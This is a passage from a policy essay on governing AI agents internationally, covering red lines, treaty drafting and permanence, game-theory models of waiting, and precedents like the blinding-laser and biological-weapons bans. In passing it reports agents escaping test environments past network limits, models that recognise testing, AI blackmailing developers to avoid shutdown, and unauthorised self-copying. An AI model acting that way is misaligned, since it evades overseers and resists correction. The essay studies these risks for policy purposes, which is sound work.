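- **Markets.** In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The regulator fined the firm $12 million for its inadequate controls and did not have to show that anyone had wanted the trades.
- **Pathogens.** Nobody can give an order to a virus. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must instead notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency.
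- **Corporations.** A large company can pursue aims that none of its employees would choose alone. Governments control it with licences, audits, fines and the threat of prison for its directors.

These examples show that institutions can govern things that don't follow commands, but AI agents might differ from them. The Scientific Panel worries that agents, unlike viruses, will come to understand safeguards and plan around them. Corporations also look for ways around rules, but they have money to lose and directors who fear prison. Agents have neither, so every penalty has to work through the people behind them, which is enough only while those people can stop the agents.

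### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known general case against treating AI as a new kind of thing. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that changed a great deal, but over decades, because organisations had to rearrange their work before they could benefit. They argue that AI methods advance faster than useful products are developed, and that those products spread through the economy more slowly still.

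This distinction weakens the argument about speed. The table above shows what AI systems can do, not what hospitals and banks let them do. Guterres's figure of a billion users is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may use AI only for an occasional question. If the distinction holds, regulators have more time than the doubling rates suggest, particularly in industries such as medicine where safety rules already slow adoption.

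Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of very capable systems with ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict the technology in anticipation of one. Much of this matches the United Nations University's advice. Simple precautions of this kind might have prevented or limited the incidents of 2026.

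Those incidents also expose a weakness in the essay. Slow adoption protects the public from harm that arises when people use AI products. Hugging Face and the Australian government were affected without adopting anything, because the agents came out of a developer's own training and tests. This kind of harm depends on how fast the laboratory moves. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the remedy, better containment, is still an ordinary one. But the company whose network is at risk cannot provide that containment, and nobody outside the developer can currently require it.

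A related view is that existing international law already covers agents. Under the rules Just Security lists, states may not use agents to violate another country's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs, and they must protect people from human rights violations by companies. The UN's voluntary cyber norms also apply, because agents act online. The Just Security article summarises the work of Partnership on AI, whose *AI Agents & Global Governance* reaches much the same conclusion.

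Both texts acknowledge that enforcement is weak, liability is unclear, and companies are not directly bound by international law. Saying that the law "covers" agents therefore somewhat overstates its reach. It covers what a government does with an agent quite well, but it covers what a government fails to prevent much less clearly, and it reaches the developer only through the government. The existing rules are a good reason not to start by writing new principles, but they would not have helped Australia learn of the intrusion any sooner.

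### What new machinery would help?

| Claim | Does it stand? | What it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| The law blames whoever gave the instruction | Mostly not; the exceptions are criminal law and private companies abroad | A company that answers for each agent, insurance, and a clear duty of care for home states |
| Approval assumes a product that stays as tested | Not for changes; yes for agents that behave differently under test | Approval of the whole installation, and measurement after release |
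| Institutions are too slow | True of the UN's AI process, but not inevitable | A deadline for reporting incidents, and short scientific briefs |
| No international body has authority over developers | Yes | National regulators with power over developers, and a right to investigate for affected countries |

Participants at the Global Dialogue heard about an Estonian initiative to develop identities and registers for AI agents, so that a public office can check who is behind an agent that contacts it (United Nations). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar system that would tie every agent to an identifiable legal person. The system would also work if the law one day treated agents as legal persons. Legislators should be wary of granting agents that status, because a company could then leave its debts with an agent that owns nothing. Registers would be useful for agents that do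 business openly. They would help less with an agent that has escaped from a test by getting past its network limits, because it is unlikely to identify itself.

Better tests depend on research that does not yet exist, and a regulator with power over American developers depends on the US government. A duty to report incidents depends on neither. The 1986 treaty on reporting nuclear accidents is a good model because it gave no international body power over reactors. It only required governments to tell each other about accidents that could cross a border, including the time, the place and what they knew of the cause. A similar agreement on AI would oblige governments to pass on reports, so each would need a law requiring developers to report incidents to it within days. Governments could agree on this in New York as a common understanding and turn it into a treaty later, without first having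 to settle whether machines make decisions.

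## Should states ban AI uses whose harm could not be undone?

Some harm from AI would leave governments with no useful response, even if it were reported. In Geneva, Guterres warned that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", according to the United Nations. Campaigners, scientists and other UN officials want states to agree in advance on "red lines", meaning prohibitions that hold whatever the expected benefit of breaking them.

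States should ban a few such uses. The strongest case is for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because the harm would be vast and permanent, the limit is fairly clear, and a country gives up very little by accepting it. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission would address a danger that may be as serious, but its best-known wording would forbid harmless software and might permit some of the worst cases.

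### Two meanings of an irreversible red line

"Irreversible red line" can mean a ban on something that causes irreversible harm, or a ban that is itself permanent. States could ban self-copying AI for only five years, even though the harm they want to prevent would last forever. They could also permanently ban chatbots that pose as humans, even though a company can correct that deception by telling the user the truth. A ban's exit and review clauses determine how long it lasts, and the case for preventing irreversible harm doesn't establish how long that should be.

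To justify a ban, the harm must be both irreversible and so large that a society could not recover from it or compensate for it, as with an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Irreversibility alone is not enough, since every road death is irreversible and no government bans cars for that reason.

### Bans on uses, behaviour and development

The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from those on how AI systems behave. Bans on development go further, because they apply before anyone has used the system.

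| What the ban covers | Example | Who has to comply | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No AI system decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Whoever uses the system, here the armed forces | When someone puts the system to that use |
| Behaviour | No AI system copies itself without permission | The developer and the operator | When the system does it, in a test or in the world |
| Development | Nobody builds a system that people cannot shut down | The developer | Before the system exists |

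A ban on use leaves the technology available for other purposes, but it requires everyone with access to comply. Only a few companies would have to cooperate with a ban on development, though it would also prevent harmless uses. Campaigners do not always distinguish between these categories. For example, the best-known list of proposals puts self-copying and shutdown under "behaviours" but words both as bans on development.

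### What campaigners and UN officials propose

That list comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French safety group CeSIA and The Future Society, a policy organisation, launched in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

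The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses no specific one. This made the call easier to sign, since a person who fears mass surveillance and one who fears engineered viruses could support the same text, but it also means that the 300 signatures are not evidence of agreement on any particular ban. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, from biological weapons to children's safety, came up at each of their workshops. They describe these results as independent, which is too strong because the same campaign convened the workshops.

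Bengio and Ressa, the Scientific Panel's co-chairs, both signed, so a government that opposes red lines could question the panel's neutrality.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an earlier proposal in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The scientists also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

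Guterres used the term "red lines" more loosely in Geneva, saying that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in justice, health care and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". These rules concern rights and responsibility, and only some of the harm they address is irreversible. A patient may die after a wrong diagnosis, but a court can quash a conviction and an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. He separately called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

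On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for independent verification and red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains (*Volker Türk opening statement* to the Human Rights Council). Agreement among this much smaller group is more realistic than agreement among the UN's 193 members. His test of when AI is "too powerful" is less helpful. He applied the phrase to AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that the first has a precedent in the Hugging Face incident and the second in published evaluations of models. But an escape depends on the strength of the barriers as well as on the model, so a company could pass Türk's test by improving its network security.

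### What became of the 2026 deadline

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline of 31 December 2026. Its organisers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February and that the Global Dialogue would define verifiable ones in July. They also hoped that by December either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. Even if this plan had succeeded, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of the year, when the campaign wants working, enforceable bans in place.

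None of the four areas of convergence from the Global Dialogue is a prohibition. The closest governments came to one was a joint statement on 22 September by leaders and ministers from the European Commission and 21 countries, including Germany, Canada and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want mandatory tests before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, but it would not forbid going further the way a red line would. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

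Guterres has since set a later deadline for a different goal, the framework for managing AI risks that he also put to the Security Council. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists elements of the framework, and a ban is not among them.

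Governments have already endorsed some red lines. The campaign points out that in 2021 UNESCO's members called for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. That text is non-binding, and five years later Türk described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, among other countries. Not all of that surveillance uses AI, but evidently even a text that every government accepts may not restrain them.

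The other example, a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, is more promising. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof urged UN members to make this legally binding, and Guterres backed a global ban, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025).

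### The value of waiting

Environmental economics offers a good argument for banning a use before anyone has proved it harmful. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if better information may arrive. A government overlooks this value if it only compares expected costs and benefits today.

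In an invented example, an AI use yields a benefit of 100 in each of two periods but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,500. Everyone learns after the first period whether it is harmful. Stopping does not help once the damage has begun.

| Choice | If the use is safe (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 200 | −1,300 | 50 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 100 | 0 | 90 |
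| Wait, learn nothing, then start | 100 | −1,400 | −50 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 40 more than starting now, even though starting now looks worthwhile because the gain of 200 exceeds the expected loss of 150. A government that waits gives up the first 100 but can refuse the use if it turns out to be harmful.

If the government would learn nothing by waiting, the result reverses, and starting now is better than waiting. Starting now is worth 50. Starting later would carry the same risk for half the reward and be worth −50, so a government that waited would do better never to start, which is worth 0.

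Whether to wait therefore depends on how likely waiting is to produce an answer. If the chance is *q*, waiting is worth 90 × *q*, since a government that learns nothing will not start. This exceeds 50 only when *q* is above about 56 per cent. That condition is hard to meet for AI, because some models can recognise when they are being tested, and a long ban without research might reveal very little.

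The case for waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose the same loss came as 750 in each period and ended when the use stopped. Starting now would then be worth 115, with an expected 25 in the first period and 90 in the second, when the government would continue only if the use was safe. Waiting would still be worth 90. Governments can often learn from use when the harm is reversible, but they need some other way to learn when it isn't.

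The example supports banning a use while research continues, and it gives governments a reason to fund that research. It gives less support to a ban on development, which might prevent the experiments that would show whether the system is safe. It also supports a delay rather than a red line in the strict sense, because a government that waits is still comparing benefits with risks.

### Will rivals wait too?

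A common objection to a ban is that rivals will cheat, so a country that observes it only falls behind. The same example shows when this objection is right. Suppose two governments face the choice, and any damage would hit both, no matter where it started. The table gives one government's expected gain.

| | The other waits | The other starts now |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 90 | −50 |
| **It starts now** | 50 | 50 |

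If the other government waits, a government does better by waiting too, so it has no reason to cheat. But if the other starts, the government that waited loses its first 100 and still runs the same risk. With these figures, a government should wait only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that its rival will wait too.

Cheating becomes attractive when going first brings an extra advantage, such as a military lead. In the example, an advantage worth more than 40 would make a government start even if it is certain the other will wait. The objection is weak for AI that launches nuclear weapons, since losing control of them would be a disaster for their owner too. It is much stronger for AI that improves itself, because many people in Washington and Beijing expect the leader in AI to gain a lot.

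According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so companies that want a limit have reason to prefer that governments impose it on everyone.

### Why a clear limit is easier to keep

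Governments that want to wait together still have to agree on what counts as waiting. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, argued that two sides can settle on a limit, even without talking, if each expects the other to recognise it. Differences of kind work better as limits than differences of degree.

Schelling's example was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. A rule of "no gas" needs no explanation, but a rule allowing "some gas" would have to settle how much, where and against whom, and each side would answer those questions in its own favour. Once one side had used a little, the other could not tell where it meant to stop.

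"No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" is a clear limit. The campaign's proposed ban on "large-scale superhuman persuasion" is vague, because governments would have to agree on how persuasive a human expert is and how many people make an operation large. A clear limit may well be more useful than a vague one, even if the clear one bans slightly too much or too little, because everyone can see when a state has crossed it.

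Even the nuclear limit is not entirely clear. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone, Xinhua reports. But suppose an AI system analyzes radar data, reports an attack and recommends a response, and a president has ten minutes to decide. The president makes the decision, but largely on the basis of the system's output. The campaign tries to cover this case by also banning AI from "critical command-and-control decisions", but whether a decision is "critical" is again a question of degree. States could start with the launch decision, where the limit is clear, and negotiate separately over early-warning systems.

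### Trying to draft a red line

The complaint that red lines are vague is easiest to judge by drafting one. Unauthorised self-replication is a fair test, because it appears in several of the proposals. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Almost every phrase causes difficulty:

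- **"Capable of".** Copying a file is one of the simplest things a computer can do. An agent that can run commands on the machine where its model is stored can probably copy the model, even if it has never tried.
- **"Replicating".** An agent may hand parts of a task to ten other agents that run on the same model. Some lawyers would call this replication, and others would call it delegation.
- **"Significantly improving".** Developers use AI to write code for its successors, and there is no agreed measure of how much of this is significant.
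- **"Explicit human authorization".** A criminal is human and can authorise anything, and a busy engineer can approve a whole day's requests with one click.

A narrower rule might read: "No developer or operator may let an AI agent copy its model to a computer without the owner's consent." The table shows how both wordings apply to five cases.

| Case | Campaign's wording | Narrower wording | Should the law allow it? |
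|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service automatically starts more copies when demand rises | Unclear | Allows it | Yes |
| Researchers study self-copying inside a sealed network | Probably forbids it | Allows it | Yes |
| An agent copies its model to a server it has hacked | Forbids it | Forbids it | No |
| An agent rents a server and copies its model there, unasked | Forbids it | Allows it, because the owner agreed to rent out the server | No |
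| A criminal orders an agent to spread across rented servers | Unclear, because a human authorised it | Allows it | No |

The narrower wording protects ordinary software but doesn't cover an agent that has money. A third version could close that gap by banning anyone from running an advanced agent unless a named person can find and stop every copy. This resembles the campaign's proposed ban on systems that people cannot shut down. But it would also rule out advanced open models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot recall the copies. China promotes such models and many poorer countries rely on them, so a debate over a technical definition would become a dispute over who has access to AI.

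Defenders of red lines can reply that law is full of vague terms, such as "reasonable care", which courts make precise case by case. That is a good reply for national law, but a treaty on AI might have no court, and a limit that needs years of rulings loses the advantage that Schelling described. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better solution, which is to combine a broad ban with lists of specific chemicals that states can update and inspectors work from. An AI treaty could ban uncontrolled self-replication in general terms and list tests and forbidden set-ups in an annex that states can update.

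Specialists could write parts of such an annex now. In a March 2026 report, the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban began a list of ways AI could be misused for chemical weapons, according to the campaign. The Scientific Panel may not recommend a ban, but it could tell governments which proposed limits researchers know how to measure.

### Could anyone check?

The clearest red line, against AI control of nuclear weapons, is among the hardest to verify because hardly any state will let foreigners inspect the software that controls its arsenal. A ban on training certain models would be easier to check in one respect, because training frontier models requires large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Few countries make the most advanced chips, so exporters could help to establish where the largest data centres are, which is a good reason for Türk to include the supply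 chain.

The campaign proposes a technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for physical material such as enriched uranium. Inspectors could monitor the training of an AI model, but the finished model is a set of files that someone can copy onto a few drives, so inspectors would struggle to trace every copy.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic. They argue that limits on frontier development and deployment can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. In its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, IDAIS also proposes reducing the inspectors' task by having developers prove their case to their own national authorities. An international body would set standards for those authorities, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. At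 the Barbados summit, Macron similarly suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, as a condition of market access.

It is hard to decide what standard of proof governments should require. The scientists who met in Beijing mentioned rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. No such guarantee exists for AI agents, so a government that insisted on one could not approve any agent today. If it accepted tests instead, it would have to decide how many were enough.

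Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the two-government example, each side needs to be about 71 per cent sure of the other, so inspections that catch many but not all breaches might be enough. Under the chemical weapons ban, inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But they can miss weapons that a state hides. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

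### Lost benefits and everyday harms

A ban can also lead to deaths, for example if it delays a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. In the value-of-waiting example, starting now would be better than waiting if the first period's benefit were above 140 instead of 100. Lost benefits can also be irreversible, since lifting a ban does not help patients who died while it was in force.

This objection is stronger for some red lines than for others. A nuclear planner might value a system that could retaliate automatically after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system for that purpose, called Perimeter, but reportedly left the final step to officers. If Soviet planners wanted a human to take that step even at the height of the Cold War, a ban on fully automatic launch would probably sacrifice little benefit.

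The campaign's proposed ban on AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction would block more beneficial uses, because a model that explains how a virus infects cells can help a vaccine laboratory as well as a weapons laboratory. France told the Security Council in September that AI makes such dual-use expertise more accessible, according to the Center on International Cooperation. States would do better to restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted laboratories than to ban such models.

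Countries with little AI of their own have particular reason to worry about missing out on its benefits, and those still trying to obtain computing power may see a ban on development as a way to keep them behind. Limits on a few dangerous uses should be much easier for them to accept, especially if the limits come with help to test AI systems locally.

Some critics worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer, such as biased welfare systems and sexualised images of children. Diplomats' time is limited, but the proposals do not ignore these harms. The campaign lists mass surveillance and child abuse images among its examples, and Türk spoke about jobs, democracy and the environment in the same speech as existential risk.

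Each everyday harm that campaigners add to the list of international bans weakens the argument from irreversible loss, which does not justify banning undisclosed chatbots internationally, for example. National laws can deal with most everyday harms, because the victims and the AI company's customers are usually within a government's reach. A short list of international bans would leave negotiators more time for these other harms.

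### Two past bans

In 1995, states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had developed such weapons but had barely begun to deploy them. The protocol has no verification system, but the ban has held, in that no army is confirmed to have used such a weapon in battle.

The protocol's wording helped, because it covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Permanent blindness is also an easy harm to understand. But the parties gave up little, because armies had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They might have lost interest in blinding lasers anyway, so the treaty may deserve only part of the credit.

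The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, as proof that rivals can cooperate despite mistrust. The convention shows that rivals can agree on a text, but the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

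The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also allows germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, which made a weapons programme easier to hide because a state could claim that a laboratory growing anthrax was working on a vaccine.

Neither ban had inspectors, so the lack of inspectors alone does not explain why the results differed. The incentive to cheat probably mattered more. A secret stock of blinding lasers would hardly change a war, but Soviet leaders apparently thought that biological weapons might. Two cases cannot prove this, but they fit the two-government example, in which a government gains from cheating only if going first brings a large enough advantage.

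A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is closer to the ban on blinding lasers. Few governments want to hand that decision to a machine, so they could adopt the ban now, without inspectors. Banning AI that replicates or improves itself would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, since the same research has peaceful uses and a state that cheated might expect a decisive lead. Governments should not rely on such a ban until they can verify compliance.

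## Should international bans on AI be permanent?

Most international bans on uses of AI should have no end date but should include a demanding way for states to relax them together. A permanent ban also has no end date, but it gives states no lawful way, or only a very hard one, to leave or relax it. Such a ban is worth having only where the possible loss is far greater than any benefit, as with letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A ban on developing the most powerful systems is a harder case, because the possible loss and benefit are both enormous and researchers are still learning about both.

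### How permanent can a treaty be?

States can write almost any duration into a treaty. The 1997 landmine ban is "of unlimited duration", but a party may withdraw if it fully explains its reasons, as the legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). "Unlimited" therefore means only that the treaty has no expiry date. Clauses that forbid withdrawal altogether are uncommon. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) gives the example of a 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, under which Cuba cannot end the lease without American consent.

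The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets general rules for ending or suspending treaties. Four of these rules matter most for a ban on AI.

| Way out | Condition | What it would mean for a ban on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (Article 54) | Every party agrees | Even a ban "for ever" ends if all its parties want it to |
| Silence (Article 56) | The treaty has no exit clause, but its parties meant to allow withdrawal or its nature implies it | Lawyers could argue either way |
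| Breach (Article 60) | Another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party | A state could suspend its own duties if a rival secretly built a banned system |
| Changed circumstances (Article 62) | Nobody foresaw the change, it removed an essential basis of consent, and it radically transforms what a party still has to do | Rarely available |

The rule for treaties that do not say how they end was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission, wanted disarmament treaties to continue indefinitely unless they provided otherwise, but the other lawyers disagreed over his list of treaty types. Drafters who want a permanent ban on AI should therefore state in the text that it is permanent.

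North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that no state could leave, and the Secretary-General said withdrawal would need every other party's consent. North Korea apparently gave in, since it submitted an overdue report in 2000 and took part in the committee's review the next year. It remained legally bound, but few people would say the treaty has protected North Koreans since.

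The rule on changed circumstances would be a poor way to correct a mistaken ban. Suppose researchers prove in 2040 that a banned system is safe. The ban would probably remain in force even though it had lost its purpose. A government could argue that it had accepted the ban only because of the danger, but states that ban a poorly understood technology surely expect to learn more about it, so the discovery would hardly be unforeseen. The government's obligation, which is to refrain from building the system, would also stay the same.

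### Rules that no state may leave

A peremptory norm is the closest thing international law has to a permanent rule. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a norm is peremptory if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no state may depart from it. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, and a state cannot escape the norm by leaving a treaty that repeats it.

The International Law Commission has listed eight examples of peremptory norms, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, according to The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*. The list is not exhaustive, but no entry concerns AI or any other specific technology. The norms already cover some uses of AI, since genocide is unlawful whatever tools its perpetrators use.

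States could not make a new AI ban peremptory just by calling it that in a treaty. A very large majority of states, from all regions, would have to accept that no state may depart from it, which is hard to imagine while the United States rejects global rules on AI. Even a peremptory norm is not strictly permanent, because a later norm of the same rank can modify it.

### What permanence would add

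Supporters of permanent bans worry that later governments will withdraw. If a treaty allows withdrawal at six months' notice, companies that want to sell a banned system and generals who fear that a rival has one will press ministers to leave. Ministers could refuse more easily if the treaty made withdrawal impossible. This worry is reasonable, since the EU has already postponed some of its own AI rules.

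A ban that nobody can leave also makes each party's promise more credible. Helfer points out that states put less effort into keeping a treaty if they fear their partners will soon quit, and that a strict exit rule discourages uncommitted states from joining. In the two-government example, an easy exit would make it harder for each side to be confident that the other would wait.

A ban without an end date, even one with an exit clause, also largely removes companies' incentive to prepare for the banned use. If a ban ends after five years, a company can spend those years collecting data, buying chips and training staff, then start on the day the ban expires. Its competitors will expect this and do the same, so the ban would delay the dangerous use without discouraging anyone from preparing for it.

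### Why states want a way out

Expecting an agreement to last a long time can help states keep it, but can also stop them from reaching it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models negotiations in two phases, in which states first bargain over the terms and then enforce them. When states expect to live with the terms for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes cheating less attractive, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms. Delay would be particularly harmful for AI, because companies can keep building the systems in question while diplomats negotiate.

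Helfer argues that an exit clause makes states more willing to join a treaty, and to promise more in it, because they can leave if it turns out badly. But states withdrew from only 191 (3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 multilateral agreements they registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. They also sometimes accept treaties without an exit clause. In a random sample of 142 agreements, mostly between two states, 40 per cent had no exit clause, and among the security agreements more than half had none.

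The length of a treaty is also a poor guide to how much it demands of states. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. In its model of a tariff agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even the threat of endless retaliation protects a cut of only about 37 per cent. Giving up a potentially decisive lead in AI would be a very large concession, and making a ban permanent does nothing to punish a state that cheats.

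Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a series of fixed-term coffee agreements required more change from the United States than the UN convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. The first coffee agreement, in 1962, limited how much each exporter could sell. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. The two sides could agree because the quotas were temporary. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

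A permanent limit on AI development could lock in today's leaders in the same way. If states banned the training of models above a certain size, companies that already had such models would keep a lead that no one else could legally close. The governments of Brazil or India would have good reason to refuse. The limit might also make a drafting mistake permanent, and the campaigners' wording on self-copying AI shows how easily such a mistake could be made.

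Koremenos recommends fixed terms when states are very uncertain about how an agreement will work out, as they are with AI. But in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she models uncertainty about how the parties will divide the gains. An unfair coffee quota costs a country some income until the next round of talks, whereas states may not get the chance to renegotiate after an engineered pandemic. Her argument is therefore much stronger for limits that mainly affect who profits from AI than for bans meant to prevent a catastrophe.

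### When is permanence worth its price?

A permanent ban gives up the benefits of a use that turns out to be safe. In the value-of-waiting example, a use worth 100 per period has a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,500. A ban that governments lift after the first period only if the use proves safe is worth 90, while a permanent ban is worth 0.

So far the permanent ban gives up 90 and gets nothing in return, because the governments never make a mistake. Suppose instead that, if the use is dangerous, they permit it anyway with probability *w*. They would then gain 100 and lose 1,500, a net loss of 1,400. Since the use has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the revocable ban is worth

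0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *w* × 1,400 = 90 − 140*w*

This falls below 0 only when *w* exceeds about 0.64. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the loss.

| Loss if the use is dangerous | Value of the revocable ban | A permanent ban is better if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 90 − 140*w* | 64% |
| 15,000 | 90 − 1,490*w* | 6% |
| 150,000 | 90 − 14,990*w* | 0.6% |

With the smallest loss, a revocable ban is better than a permanent one even if governments wrongly permit half of all dangerous uses. With a loss of 15,000, a permanent ban is better even if reviews catch nine in ten dangerous uses. People who agree on all the science can therefore disagree about permanence if they expect different losses or differ in how much they trust the people who will make the later decisions.

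The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. Cutting the benefit from 100 to 10 therefore lowers it to 6 per cent, just as making the loss ten times larger does. This is why permanence suits the ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons, where even a small risk of a later mistake outweighs the benefit of keeping the option.

The risk of a mistake also grows if governments reconsider a ban repeatedly. If each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly lifting the ban on a dangerous use, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four reviews does so is nearly 8 per cent. That is above the threshold for a loss of 15,000. In reality the chance of a mistake at each review should fall as researchers learn more, but opponents of a ban only have to win one review to end it.

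These figures assume that a permanent ban lasts. If there were a 5 per cent chance that states would abandon it and start the banned use without having learned anything, a loss of 15,000 would make the permanent ban worth −70 instead of 0. The threshold for *w* would rise from 6 to about 11 per cent. This comparison favours the revocable ban, because it ignores the chance that states would abandon that ban too, but it shows why the record of actual treaties matters.

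### How three bans have fared

#### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a fixed term of 25 years. The first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, but America's European allies worried about their security and economies and insisted on one, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. A treaty can also lock in the position of the countries that lead when it is written, as this one did by recognising as nuclear powers only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967.

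A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave at three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and argued that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

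A treaty without an exit clause would probably not have stopped North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. International inspectors had already found in the early 1990s that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent with their evidence, so it was willing to break the rules while it was a member. Without the clause, other governments could have said with more certainty that North Korea was violating the treaty, but the Security Council imposed sanctions after its nuclear test anyway.

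The withdrawal clause has a more practical flaw, because a state can build a civilian nuclear industry with the help that members receive, then leave and use it to make weapons. An AI treaty could guard against this by keeping data centres under inspection after a country withdraws, if their owners bought the chips while it was a member. The former member might expel the inspectors, but that would at least warn other countries.

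#### Landmines

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine ban since December 2025. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined. A monitoring group calls these departures the treaty's greatest test, according to CTV News' *Landmine ban treaty facing 'greatest test'* (2026).

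Finland and Poland hesitated for about 15 years before they joined the treaty in 2012, and they might never have joined without the right to withdraw. Someone who favours permanence could say that the treaty failed as soon as it became inconvenient, but Finland destroyed more than a million mines while it was a member. Although it can buy new ones, it had none to lay for over a decade.

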